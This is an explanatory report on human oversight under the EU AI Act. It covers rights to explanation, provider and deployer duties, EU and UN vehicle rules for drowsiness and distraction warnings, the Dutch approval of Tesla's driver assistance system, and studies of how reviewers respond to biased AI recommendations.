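Suppose a driver who wears tinted glasses is never distracted but gets 80 false flags in a week and a score of 20. A manager in a hurry skips the review and sends the driver a formal warning, and the driver asks why.

Article 86 may give the driver a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A formal warning that can lead to dismissal probably qualifies, while a suggestion to take a refresher course probably doesn't.

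The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The haulier should explain that the tool flagged 80 minutes, that this lowered the score to 20, that managers consider a warning below 50, and that nobody checked the clips. This would show the driver what to challenge. Saying only that "the system identified unsafe driving" would not be enough.

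The reviewer now needs 2 hours and 40 minutes to watch the 80 clips. She rejects all the flags, the score rises to 100, and the haulier withdraws the warning. She should then look at other drivers with tinted glasses. If some of them wear the glasses because of an eye condition, the false flags could lead to disability discrimination, which would be a reason to suspend scoring and report the problem. The driver can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that this right belongs to anyone with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act.

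The date from which drivers can use Article 86 is uncertain. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally that date still stands. But Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that no system is high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027, and this seems the stronger argument.

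Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an article arguing that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. However, the GDPR right applies mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 should matter most where a manager makes the decision with the help of a score, which is how most hauliers would use the tool.

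### When the haulier becomes a provider

A haulier that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system can take on all the provider's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25*, including the conformity assessment and the technical documentation. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

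Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds video analysis. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate it. He finds it harder to classify smaller changes, such as adjusting the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings. The table applies the same reasoning to the haulier:

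| What happens | Does the haulier become the provider? |
|---|---|
| It puts its own brand on the scoring tool | Yes, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently |
| It has a general-purpose chatbot rank drivers from their trip records | Probably, because it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose |
| It adds sick-leave data so that the tool also recommends promotions | Probably, unless the vendor's assessment covered this |
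| It triples the weight of phone flags in the vendor's settings menu | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| It uses unmodified scores to choose redundancies, against the instructions | Unclear, but it breaches Article 26(1) in any case |
| The vendor installs an update | No, though the vendor may need a new conformity assessment |

An organisation is most likely to become a provider by accident through its use of a chatbot. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists using general-purpose tools for a high-risk purpose among the ways an organisation can become a provider without developing anything, and a depot manager could do this in an afternoon. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of such tools into providers. He considers it unclear whether HR staff would become providers if they used a chatbot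 only to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

A vendor can give its customers more room to adjust the tool safely by assessing a wide range of settings before sale. Assessing only the default settings saves the vendor money but leaves customers with the risk of changing them. Before changing any settings, the haulier should ask which ones the assessment covered.

### One company designs the measures, another carries them out

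Even if the haulier never modifies anything, the split between provider and deployer creates a problem, because the vendor has to identify oversight measures for a depot it has never visited and the haulier has to carry them out, often without knowing why the vendor chose them. If the vendor assumed a full-time reviewer but the haulier has a safety officer who also drives two days a week, most of the false flags can go unchecked even though each company does what looks reasonable from its side.

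A contract could close part of this gap, but the Act does little to encourage one. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, such as the company that licenses an image-recognition model to the camera vendor. The AI Office's voluntary model terms would cover the same relationship, but neither the terms nor the article covers the vendor's sale to the haulier.

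The haulier therefore has to ask for the terms it needs, which could include a trial on its own lorries before it commits, notice of any update that changes the error rate, access to the logs, and the right to suspend scoring without paying for the suspended weeks. The most useful term might tie the price to the rate of false flags, since the vendor would then bear some of the cost of reviewing them. A firm with a dozen lorries will struggle to negotiate any of this alone and may have to rely on a trade association or a large customer.

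Feedback to the provider can help where contracts don't. Under Article 26(5), deployers must, where relevant, pass information to the provider for its monitoring after sale. A haulier with only two drivers who wear tinted glasses can't tell a pattern from chance, but a provider that receives rejection rates from 200 hauliers can. Hauliers can usually send these rates without the clips, which protects drivers' privacy.

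This only works if reviewers check each flag carefully. If a tired reviewer accepts every flag, the rejection rate will be zero, and the vendor could mistake that for evidence of an excellent detector. The vendor should therefore ask how long reviewers spend on each clip, and occasionally have a second person check a sample.

Some problems are visible only to the deployer, because it alone combines the products. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. When the first vendor recalibrates its system, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The same could happen to a haulier whose dispatch software uses the distraction scores. If an update lowers scores across the fleet, the dispatch software might stop assigning long routes to good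 drivers, and neither vendor would necessarily find out.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over the system. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside.

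This could happen to the reviewer. She has 12 seconds per clip, accepts a false flag, and a driver loses his job. The log contains her name beside the flag. The vendor can say that it supplied a reject button, and the haulier that it appointed a trained reviewer.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to the phrase "human in the loop". They think companies often use it to make a system look safe without explaining what the person does. They quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. The paper is a short polemic with no new data on who gets blamed, but the incentive it identifies also exists for employers, because naming an overseer costs less than fixing a detector.

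The Act largely avoids this result by placing duties on the provider (Article 14) and the deployer (Article 26), and neither article imposes a duty on the overseer personally. Fines apply to whoever holds the duty that was breached. Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*, a vendor's guide, gives the maximum for breaches of Article 26 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An authority that found the reviewer had 12 seconds per clip would have a case against the haulier for failing to support her, and possibly against the vendor if its tool produced more flags than its customers could realistically check. An employed reviewer does not face these fines because she is not a deployer. A self-employed driver who hires two others and reviews their scores herself does face them, because she is the deployer as well as the overseer.

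But fines are only one form of blame. Article 26 does not stop the haulier from disciplining the reviewer for accepting the flag, so she would have to rely on national employment law for protection. The dismissed driver would also have to seek compensation mainly under other laws. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability, which critics had already said left claimants with a heavy burden of proof.

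The log may be the reviewer's best protection, even if it seems to incriminate her. If it records how long she spent on each clip and how many were waiting, it also shows whether she could have done better. She should be able to get a copy, and to tell the haulier in writing when she has too little time. After such a warning, the haulier can hardly claim it believed she could oversee the tool.

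## What do vehicle rules require of driver monitoring built into cars?

The AI Act applies to driver monitoring built into cars only through vehicle law, so carmakers follow technical rules that cover alarms in detail but human oversight only in part. The driver has to react to an alarm at once and is also the person the system monitors, whereas a reviewer at a haulage company can watch a clip twice before deciding whether a driver was distracted.

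### Two compulsory warnings

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, lorries and buses to have a drowsiness warning and a distraction warning. Each became compulsory in two steps:

| Warning | New vehicle types | All new vehicles | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 | Delegated Regulation 2021/1341 |
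| Distraction | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 | Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 |

Vehicles designed for a top speed of 70 km/h or less do not need the drowsiness warning. Owners of older vehicles do not have to retrofit either system.

Fatigue is a factor in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) gives an estimate of 10% to 30% for distraction.

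One action can trigger both systems, for example when a tired driver's head drops and their eyes leave the road. Carmakers must design the systems so that they do not give the driver separate prompts at the same time or prompt the driver in a confusing way.

### How the car detects a drowsy driver

EU law defines the drowsiness warning as a system that assesses the driver's alertness by analysing the vehicle's own systems, so it does not have to monitor the driver's face. The European Commission recommends using steering or lane position. Tired drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and their lane position varies more. A carmaker can add other measures, including physiological ones, but the system must work in normal operation without biometric information such as facial recognition.

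If engineers set fixed limits for steering movements instead of training a model, the detector may not be an AI system, in which case the AI Act would not apply to it.

The system must switch on automatically above 70 km/h and start monitoring within five minutes. It must then work between 65 and 130 km/h, or up to the vehicle's maximum allowed speed if that is lower. It must work by day and night, but only has to be effective on multi-lane divided roads with visible lane markings on both sides. The Commission considers the warnings less useful in towns, where constant steering changes make drowsiness hard to detect.

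The rules base the warning threshold on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). The car must warn a driver at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and may do so at level 7, when the driver is sleepy but can stay awake without effort.

The carmaker can use a light and a sound or another kind of warning, and the warning can intensify until the driver acknowledges it. Better driving counts as acknowledgement, so the driver doesn't have to press a button. If the car detects a fault that prevents the system from meeting the rules, it must show a constant visual signal.

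Drivers cannot switch off the detection, but the carmaker may let them switch off the warnings. Switching the warnings back on must not take more actions than switching them off. The warnings return when the driver next starts the car, although the carmaker may make an exception for some short stops.

### Ten participants and a 40% pass mark

The carmaker must test the whole system on people, because no machine can imitate a tired person well enough. The test needs at least ten participants who did not help develop the system. They drive in a simulator or on a real road. If they drive on a real road, a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals, must be ready to intervene.

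Participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes once they have reached level 6. The carmaker compares these ratings with the warnings. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it was at least 7. Crossing the threshold without a warning normally counts as a miss. The rules recommend muting the alarm during the test, because it could wake the participant before the next rating.

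The carmaker can measure drowsiness in other ways, such as by recording brain activity or having three sleep experts rate videos independently. It must then show that its threshold matches the one on the Karolinska scale.

For each participant, the carmaker calculates the sensitivity, which is the share of drowsy episodes that the system detected. The system passes if the average sensitivity is above 40%. It also passes if the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample, is above 20%. On open roads, the required average is 35%.

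If ten participants each become drowsy once in a simulator test, the system meets the average requirement by warning five of them. On an open road, four are enough, so a lawful system can miss the other six. The Commission says it set the requirements at a "realistic and attainable" level because the technology was relatively immature and drowsiness affects people differently.

False alarms also don't affect whether a system passes. An alarm that sounded every five minutes would warn every drowsy participant and score 100%. It would breach the general requirement to avoid or minimise errors in real driving, but the European Commission sets no numerical limit for false alarms. This is a serious gap, because a driver who hears too many false alarms will probably switch the warnings off.

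### What the authorities check

The carmaker must give documents to the approval authority and its technical service, which carries out tests for the authority. The documents cover the system's inputs, the driving behaviour that triggers a warning, the evidence linking this behaviour to drowsiness, the test methods, the results for each participant and any known limits in bad weather.

The technical service checks the methods and looks for anomalies in the data. It can also ask for the raw data from test drives of its choice, including data the carmaker excluded.

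The technical service then runs at least one test, using a procedure the carmaker proposes. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning. If it gives none, the technical service may repeat the test up to twice, and must analyse the cause of any failure. The approval certificate refers to the test procedure, so a market surveillance authority can later ask for the procedure.

This gives the technical service more direct evidence than a document review would, but the pass mark still depends mainly on the carmaker's own trial. If the system uses secondary measures in addition to steering or lane position, the technical service must not share the list of those measures with the approval authority.

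### What counts as distraction

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which contain the technical rules of Regulation 2023/2590, require the car to detect distraction by tracking the driver's gaze and to warn drivers who look down for too long. Looking down means looking at an area that starts 30 degrees below eye level and includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and usually the lower dashboard.

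The time limit depends on the speed:

| Speed | Longest look down before a warning | Distance travelled in that time |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 km/h | 6 seconds | About 33 metres at 20 km/h |
| From 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | About 49 metres at 50 km/h |

The carmaker may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that it has declared in its documents. It may also choose to warn drivers at lower speeds.

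Oddly, the thresholds let a driver at 49 km/h travel about 82 metres while looking down before the car has to warn them, much further than a driver at 50 km/h. On a motorway at 130 km/h, the car travels about 126 metres in the 3.5 seconds before it has to give a warning.

The rules also leave out several kinds of distraction. The car doesn't have to react when a driver turns to talk to a child in the back seat, because the required area excludes anything more than 55 degrees to either side. It also excludes the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them, so a driver who watches a video on a phone mounted in front of the windscreen may get no warning.

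The rules also leave a gap for repeated short glances. The timer must not reset when the driver's eyes leave the area only briefly, but the carmaker decides what counts as brief, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds. A driver can type a message in a series of three-second glances without triggering the alarm if they look up long enough between them to reset the timer.

When the system reacts, it must combine a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. It can intensify the warning until the driver looks up. The driver can switch off the warnings or the whole system, depending on which options the carmaker provides, but everything comes back on the next time the car starts.

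The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023), a road safety group, called the draft rules "weak" and argued that they did not match the gravity and urgency of the problem. The European Commission said it focused on long visual distraction because experience with these systems was limited and the rules needed to leave room for innovation. Given the gaps above, ETSC's criticism seems fair, although stricter limits could have caused more false alarms while the technology was immature.

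### A clean-shaven test driver without glasses

The technical service tests the distraction warning directly. At least one test driver looks at up to 14 places in the car, including each knee, the passenger seat, the air vents and the infotainment screen. The driver looks at each place once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, on a test track or in simulated conditions.

The warning must come within 6.5 seconds in the slower test and 4 seconds in the faster one. Both limits include half a second for measurement error. If the warning doesn't come on time, the technical service can repeat the test up to twice. The system fails only if it misses both repeats for any one place, so one warning on time in three attempts is enough for each place.

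Unless the carmaker agrees otherwise, the test driver must not wear glasses, a hat or a mask, and must have no facial hair except eyebrows. The driver's eyes must also be close to the position the designers assumed. These conditions make the test easier to repeat, but a system could pass it and still work badly for a short driver with a beard and glasses.

The carmaker must fill this gap with its own evidence. It must report repeated tests with human drivers, describe the participants and show that the system works for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union". It only has to show this within the limits it has declared. For example, a carmaker could declare dark glasses as a limit and support that with evidence of how they affect performance. The European Commission sets no minimum number of participants or pass mark for these tests.

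If the camera temporarily cannot see enough of the driver's face, the carmaker must provide information about this limitation through a message in the car, in writing, or both. A paragraph in the owner's manual may therefore be enough. The drowsiness rules contain no equivalent duty.

### Why a carmaker can't simply sell the data

Both systems must work as a "closed loop". Carmakers must design them to record and keep only necessary data and to delete it immediately after processing, and may not make the data available to third parties "at any time". The distraction system can use a camera but may not identify the person in front of it.

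This limits the services that carmakers can offer to fleet managers. A carmaker that sent a haulier data on distraction events detected by the compulsory system would probably breach the rule, because the haulier, as the driver's employer, would very likely count as a third party.

The carmaker could instead run separate scoring software on images from the same camera. The European Parliament and Council restrict only the two compulsory systems, so vehicle law might allow this. But Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act would then probably apply to the scores.

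### Keeping the driver ready to take over

Many new cars can also steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long periods while the driver supervises. The driver's job is then close to that of an overseer under Article 14. They have to watch the system, notice its mistakes and take over in time. Driver monitoring checks that they can still do this.

UN Regulation 171, part of an international set of vehicle rules, covers "driver control assistance systems". Since a 2025 amendment, a European Parliament and Council regulation has made Regulation 171 compulsory for any vehicle fitted with such a system. The vehicle's distraction warning can switch itself off while the assistance system is active, if that system has suitable driver monitoring of its own.

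Regulation 171 distinguishes between disengaged hands and disengaged eyes. If the driver looks away or isn't ready to steer for too long, the car prompts them to look at the road or take the wheel. The prompts become more urgent, and the car finally instructs the driver to take back control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a controlled stop.

The driver can override the system at any time. The carmaker must explain what the system can and cannot do, and must not overstate its capabilities.

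A car that follows Regulation 171 checks whether the driver is paying attention and acts if they are not. This goes further than the notice about automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier feared providers would settle for. However, the car can only check outward signs, so it can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Automated vehicles can drive for certain periods without continuous supervision, so they need a different kind of monitoring. The car has to assess whether the driver could take over when asked. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts new implementing rules for this kind of monitoring.

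### How the Dutch authority assessed Tesla

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised" in April 2026, in a prominent test of these rules. FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving", but it is a driver assistance system, and the driver remains responsible. The news site Electrek reports that the approval falls under Regulation 171.

According to RDW, sensors follow the driver's gaze and check that the driver could grab the wheel at once, though the driver's hands don't have to be on it. If the driver isn't attentive enough, the car gives a series of signals. If the inattention continues, the driver temporarily cannot use the system.

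RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Tesla models that did not.

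That comparison may have a weakness, because RDW's explanation does not describe the drivers of the test vehicles. If they were trained testers, they may have paid more attention than ordinary owners, whose inattention driver monitoring is supposed to catch.

Evidence from ordinary use is still limited. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system on board, "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define "relevant", and serious crashes are too rare for this distance to show whether the system is safe. European rules require Tesla to report on the system once a year, but RDW is requiring monthly reports for now.

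When RDW announced the approval, it said that strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In a later explanation, it said only that the system is "at least as safe".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. ETSC asked RDW to publish its evidence and explain how the car determines whether the driver's hands are available, including whether one hand is enough. RDW replied to similar concerns in general terms, saying that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type-approval. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed.

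Popa also reports that a US congressman asked the American road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The footage of sleeping drivers is concerning, but it is weak evidence about the European version. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, RDW says the American and European software are not comparable, and Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders in the United States.

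### Changes after approval

In Europe, by contrast, Tesla has tightened its driver monitoring. According to UA.News, an update warns drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h where that speed is legal. The system also now counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation. RDW tested the update on its own track and on public roads and found no negative effects.

RDW also approved a change under which the system may exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 100 km/h zone, the system can now drive at up to 110 km/h, instead of 150 km/h.

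The product also has a new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", which RDW says will appear on the display, in the manual and in all other information for drivers. Cook reports in *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote* that Germany's transport ministry had criticised the old name as misleading. A name can encourage over-reliance more effectively than a manual can correct it, because every driver sees the name but few read the manual.

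The Dutch approval does not automatically apply elsewhere. Cook reports that Italy became the twelfth European country to permit the system. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December 2026 as a possible date for a vote on EU-wide approval. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission wants further safety changes before that vote.

BMW and Ford have such approvals as well as Tesla. According to RDW, theirs are for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

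Euro NCAP, an organisation that gives new cars safety ratings, also runs voluntary tests. Its 2026 protocol awards points for driver monitoring, including how a car reacts when the driver stops responding. A carmaker can lawfully sell a car that earns none of these points, but it may lose buyers who compare ratings.

### How the vehicle rules compare with Articles 13 and 14

Vehicle law is stricter than the AI Act in some respects and omits other protections entirely:

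| AI Act requirement | Vehicle rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can disregard, override or stop the system | Drivers can turn off warnings until the next start, and can take over from driver assistance | Largely met |
| The overseer can remain aware of over-reliance | Driver assistance must monitor attention and react, but drivers need no warning about relying on the alarms | Exceeded for driver assistance, omitted for alarms |
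| The overseer can detect malfunctions | The car must show when it detects a fault in either warning system | Partly met, because missed warnings stay invisible |
| The instructions state the system's accuracy | The authority receives test results, but neither delegated act requires a figure for drivers | Omitted |
| Where appropriate, the instructions state performance for particular groups | The authority receives details of the test participants, but drivers need not receive results by group | Omitted |
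| The provider tests whether the system meets the requirements | Both warnings must pass specified tests, partly run by a technical service | Exceeded |
| The system keeps logs, and the instructions explain them where relevant | The car must delete data from both warnings immediately | Opposite approach |

The right to override makes less sense for an alarm than for a score. A fleet manager who rejects a flag has watched the clip and may know better than the software, but a driver who mutes a drowsiness alarm may be too tired to judge whether it is right. Turning the warnings back on each time the car starts is a reasonable compromise, because the driver can silence an annoying alarm without disabling it permanently.

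Missing accuracy information is harder to defend. A driver who believes that the car will notice when they are too tired may keep going because it has stayed silent. Under rules like those in Article 13, the owner's manual might include this (an invented example):

> This system misses many drowsy drivers. In our road test, it warned four out of ten. If you feel tired, stop and rest, even if you have heard no warning.

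This would cost the carmaker almost nothing. It would also address over-reliance on the alarm itself, which the two delegated regulations ignore.

A drowsiness trial with ten participants also cannot show reliably whether the system works worse for some groups, such as older drivers. Even if a larger trial found a difference, neither delegated regulation would require the carmaker to tell buyers about it.

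Whether to keep logs is a more difficult choice, because they would help an authority find out how often alarms fail on real roads but would also record every time a driver looked away, which an employer, insurer or court might want to see. The law already allows a narrow record in another device, the event data recorder, which stores information from shortly before, during and after a crash, including the state of the car's safety systems. The data must be anonymised, and authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis. A similar approach could work for driver monitoring, with carmakers collecting anonymous counts of warnings and faults.

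### Planned revisions

The European Commission wrote both delegated regulations before lawmakers adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so it did not have Articles 13 and 14 in mind. In the recitals to the distraction rules, the Commission says it will develop and adopt further requirements by July 2027. These are to cover intermittent distraction, non-visual distraction, body movements such as looking to the rear, and technical ways to avoid distraction.

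By 7 July 2027, the Commission must also report to the European Parliament and the Council on whether the safety systems required by Regulation 2019/2144 work as intended. It could use that report to propose that drivers be given the missing information. The Commission's plans for the distraction rules do not mention accuracy figures, over-reliance or results for different groups.

In March 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules supported new regulations on drowsiness and distraction warnings. Countries adopted the distraction regulation by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. The drafters based both texts on the EU's delegated regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Distraction Warning Systems (DDADWS)*, so the same gaps may spread to other countries.

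This could also make it harder to bring in ideas from the AI Act later. If the EU adds the new UN regulations to its list of compulsory rules, a vehicle approved under them will count as approved under EU law. The EU would then have to persuade other countries to accept stronger oversight requirements, or keep additional rules of its own.

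## How well do people oversee automated systems in practice?

Article 14 and the vehicle rules depend on a person noticing that a system is wrong and acting in time. Experiments suggest that people do this inconsistently. Reviewers can fail to correct a system's bias even when they overrule many of its recommendations, and some drivers have evaded the checks meant to keep them attentive. But recruiters at a Danish job portal made an AI's shortlists fairer. How well oversight works therefore seems to depend a lot on what the overseer can see and do.

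Most of the evidence below on decisions about people comes from hiring, which is in the same area of Annex III as driver scoring.

### Professionals who overruled the AI but kept its bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023 to test whether overseers correct a discriminatory system. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

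The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, favoured Germans.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

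The professionals did not follow either system blindly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The professionals often used the ability to override that Article 14(4) requires, but they still absorbed the AI's bias, and their overrides did not cancel it out. A small bias in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, is enough to disadvantage a group. A reviewer who rejects many of a fleet scoring tool's flags may therefore still be passing on the detector's bias against drivers in tinted glasses.

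The experiment was much simpler than real hiring. Each applicant was a list of six characteristics on a screen, and the professionals earned only a few euros. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them explained how they decide at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer at a haulage company might likewise uphold doubtful flags if she thinks management wants more warnings.

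### A bias that no single case reveals

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed an AI much more closely. They recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. All the candidates were men, and the four qualified CVs were about equally good.

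Each participant first chose without AI. They then completed three more scenarios with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
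| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. In the University of Washington's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". This overstates the participants' resistance, since they departed from even the most severely biased recommendations only about one time in ten.

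However, the participants could hardly have recognised the bias. In the severe condition, the AI recommended either both white candidates or both of the others. An unbiased AI that picked two of four equally good candidates at random would also choose two from the same group a third of the time. One such list is therefore weak evidence of bias, and each participant saw only one. Five lists in a row with only white candidates would be much stronger evidence, because random choice would produce them only about once in 7,776 times.

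This affects people's ability to monitor a system and detect anomalies. A reviewer can judge every case sensibly and still miss a pattern that appears only across many cases. To notice that a camera treats some drivers worse, for example, she needs totals by group, which someone has to compile from the separate clips.

The study may also overstate how compliant people are at work. Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie and did not lead to a worse hire. Many participants had little or no hiring experience, although experience did not noticeably change the results. Wilson, Sim and colleagues also discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because participants chose the unqualified candidate, so some participants were probably not reading carefully. They discarded more trials because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

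Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by them. Severe bias against white candidates for well-paid jobs made these participants 44.6% less likely to prefer those candidates. A manager who says she takes the distraction score "with a pinch of salt" may therefore be relying on it more than she realises.

### Recruiters who made the shortlist fairer

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed recruiters' actual work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, across 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, and they can use or skip these recommendations.

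They compared how likely women and men in the database were to be selected. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance, while 0.7 means that a woman's chance was 30% lower than a man's:

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, without human selection | 0.70 |
| People the recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
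| People contacted through the recruiters' own searches after using the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

The recruiters reduced the AI's bias but did not eliminate it. For vacancies where they used the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top recommendations and 0.79 among the people they contacted from it, so they closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. This is the most reliable comparison in the study, because both figures come from the same vacancies.

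The finding that recruiters did best with the AI's help is less certain, because they chose for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The vacancies where they used it may have been easier to fill fairly. Kaya also works for Jobindex, which has an interest in showing that its process is fair.

It is also unclear whether the recruiters were correcting the AI's gender bias, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. They may have guessed gender from career details or valued kinds of experience that the AI underrated. Either would be useful, but only the first is oversight in the sense of spotting a bias and correcting it. The ratios also compare candidates with the whole database rather than with equally qualified people, and Jobindex does not know whom employers eventually hired.

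Even so, the recruiters had advantages that participants in the experiments lacked. They were responsible for the final list, knew the work, and could search the database themselves. On average, they looked at about 106 CVs for each vacancy. Kaya and Bogers found that lists became fairer at each step, from the CVs that recruiters saw to those they opened and the people they contacted. The researchers think closer scrutiny is the reason, though they did not test this.

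A reviewer who sees only the minutes that a scoring tool flags has less freedom than the recruiters. She can reject a false flag, but she cannot find a texting driver the camera missed. A vendor could add a random sample of unflagged clips so that she could catch some of these misses.

### When an override makes the result worse

An overseer can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, Vaccaro's team found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance in tasks that involved creating something but reduced it in those that involved making a decision.

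When the AI outperformed people at a task, adding a person reduced performance, but otherwise the combination tended to do better than either alone.

Arithmetic shows one reason why. Suppose that every output is either right or wrong, and that overturning a wrong output makes it right. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that she mistakenly overturns. After her review, the share of right results is:

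$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

This is higher than *a* only if:

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an AI system is right 90% of the time, an overseer improves its accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. For example, if she corrects 5 of the 10 errors in 100 cases but also overturns 6 of the 90 correct outputs, the number of correct results falls from 90 to 89.

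The fleet camera in the earlier example is at the other extreme, because only 31% of its flags are right. If both kinds of mistake count equally, even a reviewer who rejected flags at random would improve the results, because rejecting a flag is right more often than accepting it. A reviewer who can recognise a mirror check on a clip should do much better than chance, so oversight has a good chance of helping here. If the vendor improved the detector until 95% of its flags were right, careless rejections could do more harm than good.

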